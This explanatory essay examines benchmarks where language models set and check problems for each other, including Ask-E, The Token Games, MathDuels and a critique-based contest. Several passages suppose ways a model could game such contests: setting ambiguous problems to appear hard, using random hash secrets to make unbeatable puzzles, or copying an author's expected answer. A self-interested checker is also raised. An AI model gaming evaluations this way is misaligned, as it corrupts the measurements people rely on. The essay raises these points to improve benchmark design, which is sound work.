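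A problem author who gains nothing when contestants fail has no reason to write impossible problems. The organiser can then admit open research problems, though both contestants will fail many of them. She should use a checker that can reject both answers.

### Ask-E: a question that exactly one of two solvers can answer

*ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) bases its test of question writing on the third rule in the table. The contestant writes the questions, and the two solvers are used to measure how well it writes them.

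Pratt and colleagues use two solvers because, with only one, a question writer can get the desired result without any skill. A writer who wants the solver to succeed can ask for 2 + 2, and one who wants it to fail can ask for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. With two solvers, the writer has to find a question that is too hard for one but manageable for the other.

A single solver can set both the upper and lower limits on difficulty if it answers several times. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) rewards the question's author when some, but not all, of a solver's answers match. This approach needs one fewer model, though an ambiguous question can also produce mixed answers.

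Ask-E has 20 solvers, from an open model with 1.5 billion parameters to three of Google's Gemini Flash models. They form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2), and each author faces every pair ten times, making 1,900 sessions. A session has four steps:

1. The author writes a mathematics question to probe the solvers. Both answer it, and the author sees their answers with short summaries of their methods. This happens four times, and the solvers remember nothing between questions.
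2. The author writes a final question.
3. Both solvers answer it, and a third model, the cross-check solver, answers it three times independently.
4. If the three cross-check answers disagree, the session earns nothing. If they agree, the author succeeds when exactly one solver's answer matches them.

In one session, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions for a 3-billion-parameter Mistral model and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. Both solvers answered three of the four probing questions correctly. On the other, the Mistral model miscounted the eight-letter strings of A, B and C that never contain "AB", giving 1,393 instead of 2,584. Gemini then asked about six-letter strings of A, B, C and D with the same restriction. It succeeded because Qwen and the cross-check solver answered 2,911, while the Mistral model answered 2,397.

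Of the five models that wrote questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest success rate, at 44.9%. Qwen3.5-27B reached 37.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 37.2%, Qwen3.5-4B 27.2% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 25.2%. The weaker question writers failed mainly by writing questions that both solvers could answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded most often when a small model faced a large one, and least often when both solvers were strong.

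Pratt and colleagues argue that an author must understand a question's solution to judge its difficulty this precisely. As evidence, they trained Qwen3.5-4B to write such questions without telling it whether its answers were right. Its average score on 400 olympiad-style problems rose from 43.9% to 44.9%, and it improved on two of three other sets. These gains are too small to show whether the argument is correct.

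Trial and error may explain part of the question writers' success. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 50 questions without probing any solver, they separated a pair only 16.3% of the time. But the instructions let a writer reuse a probing question, and if the two solvers gave different answers to it, at most one was right. If each of the four probing questions had an independent 16.3% chance of separating the pair, at least one would do so 51% of the time. Trial and error alone would achieve less than 51%, because the successes without probing were concentrated in pairs containing the weakest solvers. Still, a writer could gain a good deal from four attempts without understanding the mathematics any better.

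Pratt and colleagues let either solver be the one that succeeds so that they wouldn't need a trusted ranking of the solvers. The weaker solver had the right answer in only 75 (8.8%) of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 853 successful sessions. The researchers defined the weaker solver as the one with fewer correct answers on the same ten questions, which partly explains the low figure. In five flips of a fair coin, for instance, the rarer side comes up 31% of the time on average. But 8.8% is low enough to suggest that most of the gaps between solvers were real.

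These sessions can't rank the two solvers fairly, because the author studies both before choosing the final question. The author may have found a narrow weakness in a model that is better at most other things. To compare the solvers, an organiser needs problems chosen without knowledge of how either would answer.

The cross-check is the weakest part of the design. Three matching answers show that a model is consistent, but a model can make the same mistake three times, and Ask-E then treats the mistake as the truth. Take the equation with the disputed number of solutions, and suppose that 1,152 is right but the cross-check solver always answers 1,296:

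- If one solver answers 1,152 and the other 1,296, the author succeeds, but Ask-E credits the wrong solver.
- If one answers 1,296 and the other 1,000, the author succeeds although nobody solved the problem.
- If both answer 1,152, Ask-E records the question as too hard.

The requirement of three matching answers rejected at most 1% of any author's sessions. Pratt and colleagues reply that the cross-check helps to show whether the author produced the intended pattern, in which one solver agrees with the cross-check and the other doesn't. It isn't there to verify answers. Because Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the cross-check solver and the leading author, they also tested whether the choice of model mattered by regrading every session with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. No author's success rate moved by more than 0.6 percentage points.

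This supports the ranking of authors, but it is weaker evidence about individual questions, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Two strong models may also make the same mistake. This risk is probably small in Ask-E, because the cross-check solver is likely to be stronger than the models it checks. But an organiser comparing the strongest models available would have no stronger model to check them.

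### Problems that are meant to be impossible

A contestant can correctly answer a problem with no solution by saying that none exists and explaining why. An organiser who requires problems to be solvable can still accept such problems if the author supplies a proof of impossibility instead of a solution.

Yang and Wang tested 14 models on 30 pairs of engineering problems. Each pair has a valid version and a flawed one, in which a single changed number or assumption makes the situation physically impossible. In one pair, a loaded beam rests on ground that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The valid version includes a gauge reading that matches this lift, while the reading in the flawed version puts the end 2.84 mm below where it started.

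Yang and Wang required two independent solution methods to agree on every numerical answer to one part in a million, and used both methods to confirm that each flawed version was impossible. They didn't warn the models that a problem might be flawed. The models had to mark each reply "solved" or "cannot solve", and Yang and Wang counted "cannot solve" or a missing answer as a rejection.

A model that solves more valid problems than another can still be worse at rejecting flawed ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16. But GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 flawed problems, while Opus 4.8 rejected only 7.

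The flawed problems alone aren't enough, because a model could get a perfect score on them by rejecting every problem. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems but also 14 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

A model may notice a flaw and still fail to reject the problem. Three recent Claude models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. In 11 of these replies, the model pointed out the flaw, answered a corrected version and still marked the original "solved". AI raters classified the replies and no human experts checked their work, but the numbers in the 11 answers did fit a corrected problem. A program that reads only the status would count all 11 as failures, but an engineer reading the full replies might find them useful.

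Yang and Wang then tested four Claude models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked them to name and explain any defect. The table compares this form with new runs of the original. "Both" counts the pairs in which a model solved the valid version and rejected the flawed one.

| Model | Pairs | Flawed rejected, old → new form | Valid solved, old → new form | Both, old → new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
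| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Sonnet 5.5 beats Opus 5 by 26 pairs to 12 with the old form, but Opus 5 wins by 30 to 25 with the new one. The reversal may be partly due to an unusually poor run by Opus 5 with the old form, since it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs with that form. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model in between or its results vary that much. The problems also come from only five families, so other kinds of flaw might give different results.

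An organiser who includes impossible problems should therefore offer a "flawed" status and give credit only when a model handles both versions of a problem correctly. If the contestants write the problems, she can also award the round to a solver who shows that a problem is impossible, so that its author has nothing to gain from writing it. A bare "cannot solve" shouldn't win, because the solver may only have found the problem hard. Apart from gpt-oss-120b, these models named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections, so requiring a reason would have made almost no difference to most of them.

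## Letting the models set each other's problems

In 1535 the mathematician Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest in Venice. Each man gave a notary thirty problems for the other, and whoever solved more within forty or fifty days would win. Tartaglia solved all thirty and Fior solved none, according to History News Network's *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice (Excerpt)*.

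Tartaglia claimed that he had solved all of Fior's problems in only two hours. In his account, which MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan* gives in translation, the problems all reduced to one kind of cubic equation, such as x³ + x = 5, so Fior had tested the same piece of knowledge thirty times. Tartaglia said he had discovered a general rule for these equations eight days before the sealed problems were due. His own thirty problems were all different.

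By custom, contestants were not supposed to set problems they couldn't solve themselves, though some did. Tartaglia later accused another opponent, Lodovico Ferrari, of setting him a problem about a triangle without having a general rule for solving it. A similar problem had appeared in print with an answer (sides of 15, 20 and 25), but Tartaglia did not think having a solution was enough.

Two benchmarks from 2026 revive this kind of contest for language models, and they differ mainly in how they check the answer given by the model that wrote the problem. The Token Games runs a program on that answer before the opponent sees the puzzle. MathDuels accepts the answer unless a solver disagrees, in which case it asks a model to settle the dispute.

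### A round of The Token Games

Henniger and Poesia released The Token Games in February 2026 and later expanded it to 18 models. Each puzzle is a short Python function that returns true or false, and a solution is any input that makes it return true. In one duel, DeepSeek-V3.2's puzzle required a whole number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 754,241 when divided by 1,022,117. A computer can test any proposed number instantly, but reading the code doesn't show which number works.

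A round has up to four steps:

1. The author looks at earlier puzzles from the duel and their outcomes, reasons in private, and submits a new puzzle with its own solution.
2. A program runs the puzzle on that solution. If the result is false or the code crashes, the solver gets a point and the round ends.
3. If the solution works, the solver receives the code without the author's notes and submits an input.
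4. The program runs the puzzle on the solver's input. If the result is false, the author gets a point. If it is true, the round is a draw.

The models swap roles after each round, and whichever has more points after 14 rounds wins the duel. DeepSeek's round ended at step 2 because its own answer of 123,456 failed the test.

Step 2 keeps out impossible puzzles even if nobody recognises them as impossible. Grok 4.20 once set a puzzle requiring a number that equals zero and has a negative reciprocal. The puzzle relied on "negative zero", which exists in computer arithmetic, but Python raises an error when dividing by any kind of zero. No input could have worked, so Grok's sample solution failed and its opponent got the point.

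A valid puzzle can still be much easier than its author meant it to be. DeepSeek wrote another puzzle whose intended answer, 233,341,700,023, required some number theory to work out. GPT-5.5 found that 1 also worked. The program correctly accepted 1, because the rules allow any solution.

The program is equally literal about format. In one round, Claude Opus 4.8 found the exact answer the author had in mind but lost the point because it put the answer in backticks, as people do when quoting code. An organiser who wants to measure reasoning should strip such marks before running the test.

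This method works only for questions whose answers a program can test. For example, a model could ask for one solution to the equation for which two models gave the number of solutions as 1,152 and 1,296, because a program can check a solution by substituting it into the equation. A question about the number of solutions would need a program that counts them, and an organiser with such a program could have used it to settle the original disagreement.

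### When a difficult puzzle pays

Let v be the chance that the author's own solution is valid, and s the chance that the opponent solves a valid puzzle. The author wins a point with probability v(1 − s) and gives one away with probability 1 − v. Its expected gain over the opponent is therefore

v(1 − s) − (1 − v)

The table shows this calculation for three kinds of puzzle. The last column shows the result if the penalty for an invalid puzzle were half a point instead of a whole one.

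| Puzzle | v | s | Expected gain | With half the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and safe | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fairly hard | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Very hard | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.10 |

Under the actual rules, an author does about equally well with easy puzzles that it almost never gets wrong and with fairly hard ones that it gets wrong 30% of the time. Very hard puzzles lose points on average, even though the opponent fails 70% of the valid ones. Halving the penalty would make fairly hard puzzles clearly the best choice, and very hard ones would gain points on average.

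A puzzle that anyone can solve, such as "find x so that x equals 7", has v = 1 and s = 1 and earns nothing. To earn a positive score, an author needs v to be above 1/(2 − s). If the opponent solves half of the author's valid puzzles, more than two thirds of the author's own solutions have to be right. Even if the opponent solves none of them, more than half of the author's solutions have to be right.

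Most contestants failed this test. Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels, in which every model met every other six times, at a total cost of about $2,350. The models wrote 12,852 puzzles:

- Opponents solved 55.6% of them.
- Another 28.2% were invalid, because the author's own solution failed.
- The remaining 16.3% won a point for the author.

An author therefore lost 0.12 points per puzzle on average. By the paper's counts, 10 of the 18 models lost more points as authors than they won, so they would have scored better by writing only trivial puzzles.

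The instructions may explain some of this. They tell the author to make the puzzle as hard as it can and warn of a penalty for a wrong solution, but they don't give the size of the penalty or mention that a solved puzzle is a draw. An author that follows them literally will write puzzles too ambitious for the scoring rule. The organiser of a similar contest should state the points in the prompt, unless she wants to measure how models behave without that information.

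The models wrote more invalid puzzles as a duel went on, from 207 (out of 918) in the first round to 254 in the last, although the number of puzzles that beat the opponent also rose, from 117 to 174. One reason may be that the models weren't shown their own invalid puzzles. The paper's pseudocode leaves these out of the history, although its text describes models learning from them.

### What the winning puzzles tested

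The two highest-rated models relied heavily on cryptography. Henniger and Poesia had a small model label the puzzles by topic, and it labelled 48.3% of GPT-5.4's as hashing and 50.7% of GPT-5.5's as cryptography. Three other solvers attempted the valid puzzles from all the duels and found cryptography hard, solving 45% of the puzzles with that label compared with 94% of those about manipulating digits. They solved only 23% of GPT-5.4's puzzles and 34% of GPT-5.5's, but 96% of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

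Some hashing puzzles can be solved, unlike the kind described earlier, in which the author hashes a random string. The models seem to have worked without running code, since many invalid puzzles came from arithmetic mistakes, and computing a real hash by hand is long and error-prone. GPT-5.5 often used published values instead. For instance, it turned the header of the first Bitcoin block into a puzzle, which Claude Opus 4.7 solved by remembering the number that completes the header. In another puzzle, GPT-5.5 wrote a 64-digit constant from memory, got one digit wrong and lost the point.

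With a code tool, a model could easily write an unbeatable puzzle by hashing a random string and asking its opponent to find the input. If both models did this with a fresh string in all seven rounds they set, every duel would end 7–7. The difficulty of computing hashes without a computer may protect The Token Games more than its rules do, so an organiser who allows tools should ban random secrets or limit the number of possible inputs to a puzzle.

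The models that wrote the puzzles later tried to solve them again without notes. For 5.0% of the valid puzzles, neither the author on this second try nor the original opponent found the answer. All of these puzzles had won points because the opponent had failed. Winning puzzles made up 22.6% of the valid ones, so the author couldn't find its own answer again for about 22% of the winning puzzles (5.0 / 22.6). The raw counts give almost the same result, 479 of 2,090, or 23%.

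The share varied widely from one author to another:

| Author | Puzzles that won a point | Of these, author failed to solve again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 431 | 99 | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 273 | about 19 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 241 | 46 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 205 | 74 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 133 | 55 | 41% |

Tartaglia would have objected to these wins, but the figures show only roughly how many of his objections would have been justified. The author had one attempt at its own problem and might have succeeded on a second. The figures can also err in the other direction, because a model that chose a password when it wrote a puzzle may guess the same password when it tries to solve it. That success would reflect consistent habits, and an equally able model might have no way to find the answer.

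### A better solver with a lower rating

GPT-5.5 entered the tournament twice, at its highest reasoning effort and at low effort. At low effort it solved 89.3% of the valid puzzles it faced, compared with 69.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It also won 9.5% of its rounds as author, compared with Haiku's 1.8%. Yet its Elo rating was 739 and Haiku's was 1000, which implies that Haiku would take about 82% of the points in duels between them, counting a draw as half a point.

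The reason is the number of invalid puzzles. Every model wrote 714 puzzles and faced 714, so the published counts show where each point came from:

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.5, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won: opponent failed its puzzle | 431 | 273 | 13 | 68 |
| Won: opponent's puzzle was invalid | 259 | 220 | 176 | 219 |
| Lost: own puzzle was invalid | 44 | 69 | 23 | 474 |
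| Lost: failed opponent's puzzle | 5 | 12 | 164 | 53 |
| Points won and lost | 690–49 | 493–81 | 189–187 | 287–527 |
| Elo rating | 1746 | 1445 | 1000 | 739 |

At low effort, GPT-5.5 submitted wrong solutions to two thirds of its own puzzles and lost 474 points. Haiku wrote easy puzzles and lost 23. The "win rate as author" that Henniger and Poesia report doesn't show this difference, because invalid puzzles and solved puzzles both count as failures to win, but the author loses a point only for invalid ones.

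Opponents failed 28.3% of the low-effort version's valid puzzles, the fifth-highest share in the tournament. That version apparently tried to write puzzles like those GPT-5.5 can write at full effort but did too little working to get the solutions right. If it had written only trivial puzzles, it would have won 219 points and lost 53.

Whether Haiku deserves the higher rating depends on what the organiser wants to know. Henniger and Poesia regard it as a strength of the format that a model has to judge its own limits, and knowing when one's answer is wrong is certainly useful. But if an invalid puzzle were worth nothing to either side, GPT-5.5 at low effort would have finished 15 points ahead over the tournament and Haiku 151 behind. (This assumes that they would have written the same puzzles under the other rule.)

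The same penalty affects the whole ranking. Of the 5,711 points in the tournament, 3,621 (63%) came from invalid puzzles, where the solver scored without attempting anything. Invalid puzzles by two weak authors, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-4o, account for a third of these points. The ratings are therefore a misleading measure of puzzle-solving for models that solve well but write puzzles carelessly.

### How MathDuels builds and checks a problem

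*MathDuels*, from April 2026, covers questions that a simple program can't test. The author writes an ordinary mathematics problem and an answer in the form of a single number or expression. Each of the 19 contestants wrote 30 problems, five in each of six fields of mathematics, which prevents a contestant from doing what Fior did and asking about the same thing every time. (Five of the 19 were low-effort or smaller versions of other entries.)

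The author works in three stages:

1. It receives a field, such as topology, and writes instructions for producing a hard problem in that field.
2. It receives its own instructions and writes a problem with an answer.
3. It rewrites the problem to make it harder, in one or more rounds.

The researchers tested the stages on the four strongest problem writers. When these models wrote problems in a single step, solvers got 5.1% of 432 attempts wrong. Adding the self-written instructions raised the error rate to 9.5%, and adding the third stage raised it to 25.0%. Solvers that could run code still got 21.1% wrong, so most of the added difficulty didn't come from long calculations.

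All 18 other models then attempt each problem, and a program compares their answers with the author's. The program can recognise that two differently written expressions are equal, but it can't determine whether either is correct. If every solver agrees with the author, MathDuels accepts the answer without further checks. Otherwise, a checker receives the problem, the author's answer, and the disagreeing solvers' answers and reasoning. The checker was GPT-5.4 at high effort, which was also one of the contestants.

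The checker first decides whether the problem has a single, well-defined answer. If it doesn't, the problem is dropped from the contest. Otherwise the checker picks the correct answer from those given, and this becomes the new reference answer even if the author gave a different one.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, set the problem of counting the subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 in which no two numbers differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. This is the same as choosing hours on a clock face so that no two are within two hours of each other. Kimi gave the answer as 199, which the checker corrected to 98. A program can confirm 98 by trying all 4,096 subsets. MathDuels therefore kept a sound problem, which 16 models received credit for solving, whereas The Token Games would have thrown out a puzzle with a wrong sample solution.

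The procedure has no outcome for a sound problem on which every answer is wrong. The checker can only reject the problem or select an answer, so if it correctly decides that the problem is sound, it has to reward a wrong answer. An organiser could fix this by adding "none of these" as an option and treating such a problem as unsolved until someone finds the answer.

The checker excluded 11 of the 570 problems. The researchers used a Rasch model to analyse the 10,062 attempts at the remaining 559. About 218 of these problems (39%) were solved by every solver, so they did nothing to separate the solvers, despite the three stages designed to make the problems hard.

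### What a wrong answer costs the author

MathDuels rates each model as an author by the average difficulty of the problems it writes. If a model answers one of its own problems wrongly, that problem counts for no more than the average difficulty of those it answered correctly. This cap is meant to keep models from raising their ratings with problems that nobody can solve.

Suppose those average 1,400 on the Elo scale. A problem of difficulty 2,000 counts as 2,000 if the author's answer was right and as 1,400 if it was wrong. A problem of difficulty 1,000 counts as 1,000 even if the author's answer was wrong. Problems that the checker finds ill-posed drop out of the average.

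The cap removes the reward for unsolvable problems but doesn't penalize them, so an author has little reason to be careful. If this author tries for a difficulty of 2,000 and gets the answer wrong, it does no worse than if it had written another typical problem. GPT-5.5 at low effort would probably have done much better as an author under these rules than it did in The Token Games, where it lost a point for each mistake.

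A model could even gain by setting ambiguous problems. If half the solvers read a problem differently from its author, and the checker accepts the problem and the author's answer, those solvers all fail and the problem appears very difficult. The small number of exclusions doesn't show whether this happened, because it happens only with problems that the checker fails to exclude. An organiser can discourage it by deducting points for each excluded problem, provided she trusts the checker enough to penalise contestants based on its decisions.

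### Mistakes that trigger no check

If the author and all the solvers make the same mistake, MathDuels never calls the checker. Up to 218 problems went unchecked in this way, and nobody knows how many of them have wrong reference answers.

These mistakes distort the ranking of solvers less than one might expect, because a problem that everyone "solves" gives every solver the same credit, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. They would matter more if someone used the problems for another purpose, such as testing a new model. If the new model gave the right answer, it would disagree with the rest, and whether it got credit would depend on the checker.

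An author's mistake is more likely to be caught when there are more contestants. In MathDuels it has to get past 18 solvers, several of them weak enough to trigger a check by accident through errors of their own. In a contest between two models, it goes unchecked if the single solver agrees with the author. Suppose the correct answer to the earlier equation is 1,152 but the author's answer is 1,296. A solver who also answers 1,296 gets credit at once, while one who answers 1,152 gets credit only if the checker overrules the author. The solver is then better off predicting the author's answer than finding the right one. An organiser with two contestants should therefore check every problem or bring in several outside solvers just to raise disagreements.

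Replacing the checker doesn't test for unanimous mistakes, because the rules don't call for one when everyone agrees. The organiser could have experts solve a random sample of the problems on which everyone agreed. If they solved 50 and found no wrong reference answers, she could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of those problems had one.

### A checker that is also a contestant

GPT-5.4 ruled on disputes about its own answers and about problems it had written. It also had the highest solving rating, 2268, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2214. Even without deliberate cheating, a model that accepts a line of reasoning when solving a problem may well accept it again when checking the answer.

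A few rulings could create a lead of that size. If two models each attempted 530 equally difficult problems, and one failed 10 while the other failed 13, their ratings would differ by 47 Elo points. The strongest solvers fail so rarely that each disputed problem has a large effect on their ratings.

To test the checker, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro repeat its work on 414 problems. The two models agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time, and on problems that both kept, they chose the same answer 99.4% of the time. The researchers examined the two disagreements about answers by hand and found that each checker had been wrong once. Taking the most common answer from three attempts corrected both mistakes. The researchers conclude that the ranking would be essentially the same with either checker, but they don't report a recalculated ranking.

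The 97.5% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because so few problems were excluded. If all 11 excluded problems were among the 414, a checker that never excluded anything would have agreed with GPT-5.4 on 403 of them, or 97.3%. The two real checkers disagreed on roughly 10 problems, nearly as many as were excluded in the whole contest. They could have excluded largely different problems and still agreed 97.5% of the time.

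The agreement about answers is more reassuring. Gemini disagreed with GPT-5.4 on only two of about 400 problems, and it should have disagreed more often if GPT-5.4 had regularly favoured its own wrong answers. But the two models could have made the same mistakes, and the researchers checked by hand only the cases in which they differed. Gemini was also a contestant, and no contestant could be a neutral checker because each had either written or attempted every problem.

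People could handle the remaining disputes with a reasonable amount of work. If the organiser ran both checkers and passed on only the cases where they disagreed, an expert would have about a dozen cases to examine from the 414 problems. The organiser should also include a sample of the cases where the checkers agreed, since any mistakes they share would be there.

### Writing problems and solving them

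Both contests aim to measure something that an ordinary exam can't, namely how well a model writes problems. In MathDuels, the best solver was not the best author. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems, which other models solved only 62.9% of the time on average, and this put it first overall:

| Model | Solving rating (rank) | Authoring rating (rank) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2214 (2nd) | 1624 (1st) | 1919 |
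| GPT-5.4, high effort | 2268 (1st) | 1473 (2nd) | 1870 |
| Grok 4.20, high effort | 1950 (7th) | 1020 (last) | 1485 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 1264 (last) | 1226 (8th) | 1245 |

The researchers found that models that are good at setting problems tend to hide a problem's structure, while weak ones set textbook exercises. GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem full of technical machinery, and 17 models solved it because the machinery makes the method clear. Only 11 solved GPT-5.2's much simpler-looking question about colouring the corners of a 12-sided figure red, blue and green. The colouring must use each colour four times, never put the same colour on neighbouring corners, and have each colour follow each other colour a fixed number of times. The solver has to find a good way to count before any standard method applies.

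The results for Grok 4.20 and low-effort Gemini 3 Flash suggest that solving and writing problems are quite different skills, and the researchers describe them as "partially decoupled". Across all 19 models, the correlation between the solving and writing rankings is about 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The corresponding correlation in The Token Games was 0.81.

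Some of the difference between the solving and authoring rankings in MathDuels is probably noise. Each solving rating is based on about 530 attempts, but each authoring rating is based on only 30 problems, and random error in either ranking makes the two look less alike. The Token Games had 714 puzzles from each author and found a closer match between the rankings. The two contests also used different models and tasks, so this comparison doesn't establish how much of the difference is noise, but an organiser who wants to rank authors should collect far more than 30 problems from each.

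A contest of this kind should also stay difficult as models improve, because stronger contestants write harder problems. MathDuels offers some evidence for this. Of the problems written by the two newest entrants, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 27.6% were missed by at least one of the three best older solvers, compared with 8.0% of the problems written by everyone else. The paper gives the newcomers' total as 275 problems, which can't be right if each wrote 30, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

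MathDuels averages each model's solving and authoring ratings to get its overall rating, but nothing in the data requires equal weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro stays ahead of GPT-5.4 until solving counts for about 74% of the total. Even with equal weights, its lead is uncertain because the 95% intervals, 1856 to 2000 for Gemini and 1798 to 1975 for GPT-5.4, overlap for most of their length. An organiser who only wants to know which model solves problems better should leave authoring out. GPT-5.4 then leads by 54 points, though that lead depends on an answer key that GPT-5.4 helped to decide.

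## Deciding correctness by checking specific claims of error

The checker in MathDuels has to work out which of several answers to a problem is right, which can be as hard as solving the problem. Marro and colleagues instead have one model search another's answer for mistakes, so the checker only has to decide whether a particular alleged mistake is real.

Checking a specific claim of error can take far less work than certifying a whole answer. To certify a 50-page proof, a reader has to confirm every step, because a single false one can ruin it. But if a critic says that a claim on page 31 about all even numbers fails for 6, the reader can test the claim with 6 without following the other 49 pages.

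### Witnesses of error

The number 6 in this example is a witness, meaning that it proves an error and a checker can verify it from a short excerpt of the answer. A witness can also be a mistake in one line of algebra, a test that a program fails, or two statements in the same answer that contradict each other.

Marro and colleagues call an answer "critique-resilient" if no critic, following the contest's rules, produces a witness against it that the checker upholds.

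An answer that survives this search may still be wrong, and the strength of the evidence that it's correct depends on what share of real errors the critics usually find. An organiser can estimate this share by planting mistakes in correct answers to solved problems and counting how many the critics catch, though planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones.

### How a round works

1. The author writes a question and answers it. Every other model may challenge the author's answer or claim that the question is ill-posed. A single upheld challenge removes the question.
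2. The opponent answers the question. If it can't, the author wins.
3. The author either accepts the opponent's answer, which gives the opponent the win, or names an error and supplies a witness.
4. The two models debate the claim for up to five turns each, and either may concede early.
5. The models that aren't involved vote on the claim. A unanimous vote settles it.
6. If the vote is split, people read the claim, the witness and the debate, and decide. If they can't, the organiser drops the round.

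The author may also claim that an answer is too obscure to check. If the judges agree, the author wins, just as it would for a proven error.

### A dispute from start to finish

Suppose the disputed number of solutions is the number of ordered pairs of whole numbers (x, y), each from 0 to 1,240, for which x² + y² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,241. A computer can settle this by trying every pair, so the problem is too easy for a real contest, but that makes the steps easy to follow.

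Model A writes the question and gives 1,152 as its answer. It factors 1,241 as 17 × 73, counts the solutions for each prime separately, and multiplies the counts. For an odd prime p, a standard rule gives p − 1 solutions if p leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and p + 1 if it leaves 3. Both primes leave 1, so the answer is 16 × 72 = 1,152.

Another model objects that the question is ambiguous because (0, 1) and (1, 0) might count as one solution. A points to the word "ordered", and the uninvolved models unanimously reject the objection. No other model raises one, so the question now counts.

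Model B uses the same rule but counts 18 solutions for 17 and 72 for 73, so it answers 1,296. Model A claims that the 18 is wrong, because 17 = 4 × 4 + 1 and B's own rule therefore gives 16.

B disputes this and cites a theorem that a curve of this kind has p + 1 points, which would make 18. A replies that the theorem's count includes two "points at infinity", which geometers add for convenience but are not pairs of numbers. A also points out that the same argument would give 74 for the other prime, where B used 72.

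Five of the six uninvolved models uphold A's claim, but one accepts B's theorem, so the dispute goes to a mathematician. She can check the claim without knowing the theorem, because for the prime 17 there are only 17 × 17 = 289 pairs to try. A few lines of code find 16 solutions, so she upholds the claim and A wins the round.

She has now confirmed that B made a mistake, but not that the answer is 1,152. The answer also depends on the count for 73 and on the decision to multiply, and nobody asked her about either.

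B would have won with a wrong answer if A had accepted 1,296 or disputed a correct step, for example by denying that 17 × 73 is 1,241. Under the rules, the judges must reject a claim that misidentifies the fault, even if they notice the real fault themselves.

### Eight models and ninety hours

Marro and colleagues ran this contest with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to four of the strongest models of late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale). Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for 352 in total. Each question went to the other seven models, for up to 2,464 answers. Models could review and revise their own questions, answers and critiques up to five times.

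| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 2,464 |
| To questions that survived step 1 | 1,897 |
| The opponent gave an answer | 1,819 |
| The author accepted it | 1,201 |
| The author named an error | 618 |
| Judges unanimously upheld the claim | 566 |
| Judges unanimously rejected the claim | 10 |
| Judges split, so people decided | 44 |

The last three figures add up to 620, two more than the number of claims. Authors won 671 rounds and opponents won 1,226. Since 78 of the authors' wins came from missing answers, the judges and people together must have upheld 593 claims and rejected the other 25.

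People also ruled on 17 claims about the questions or the authors' own answers, and on 125 from preliminary runs and earlier attempts at writing questions. In total, they made 186 rulings in about 90 hours, roughly half an hour each. The adjudicators had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science, could use any tool, including language models, and could skip questions outside their competence. At that rate, marking all 1,819 answers would have taken about 900 hours, and a whole answer probably takes longer to check than a single claim.

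Most of this saving comes from accepting unanimous votes without human review, so nobody notices if all six judges make the same mistake. An organiser should therefore have people review a random sample of unanimous verdicts as well as the split ones.

The researchers disclosed that three of them worked at Microsoft, which makes Phi-4, one of the models compared. The lead researcher had also received funding, directly or indirectly, from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

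### Can GPT-3.5 stand in for an expert?

Marro and colleagues then used each of the eight models in place of the human adjudicators, hiding which models were in the dispute. They report that all eight, including GPT-3.5, consistently agreed with the humans. When GPT-3.5 or either of two other models adjudicated, the ranking of the models as solvers had a correlation of 1.000 with the ranking based on human rulings. For the other five, the correlation was 0.976, which means that two adjacent models swapped places.

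On their project page, Marro and colleagues informally conclude from this that if GPT-3.5 can correctly benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

The stable ranking weakly supports this conclusion, because people directly decided only 44 of the 1,897 results. Deciding those 44 by coin toss would have left about 98% or more of the results unchanged.

A separate comparison used GPT-5.4, which was not a contestant, as a substitute for the truth:

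| Model | Its answers that were correct | Its agreement with GPT-5.4 about critiques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15.7% | 95.3% |
| Phi-4 | 31.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o | 39.1% | 88.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.5% | 91.9% |
| The four strongest | 96.7–98.9% | 93.9–96.3% |

GPT-3.5 could rarely solve these problems, yet it agreed with GPT-5.4 about critiques as often as the strongest models did. This is weak evidence that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one, because almost all the claims in this contest were valid. A judge who upheld every claim without reading it would have matched the contest's verdicts on 593 of 618 claims (96%).

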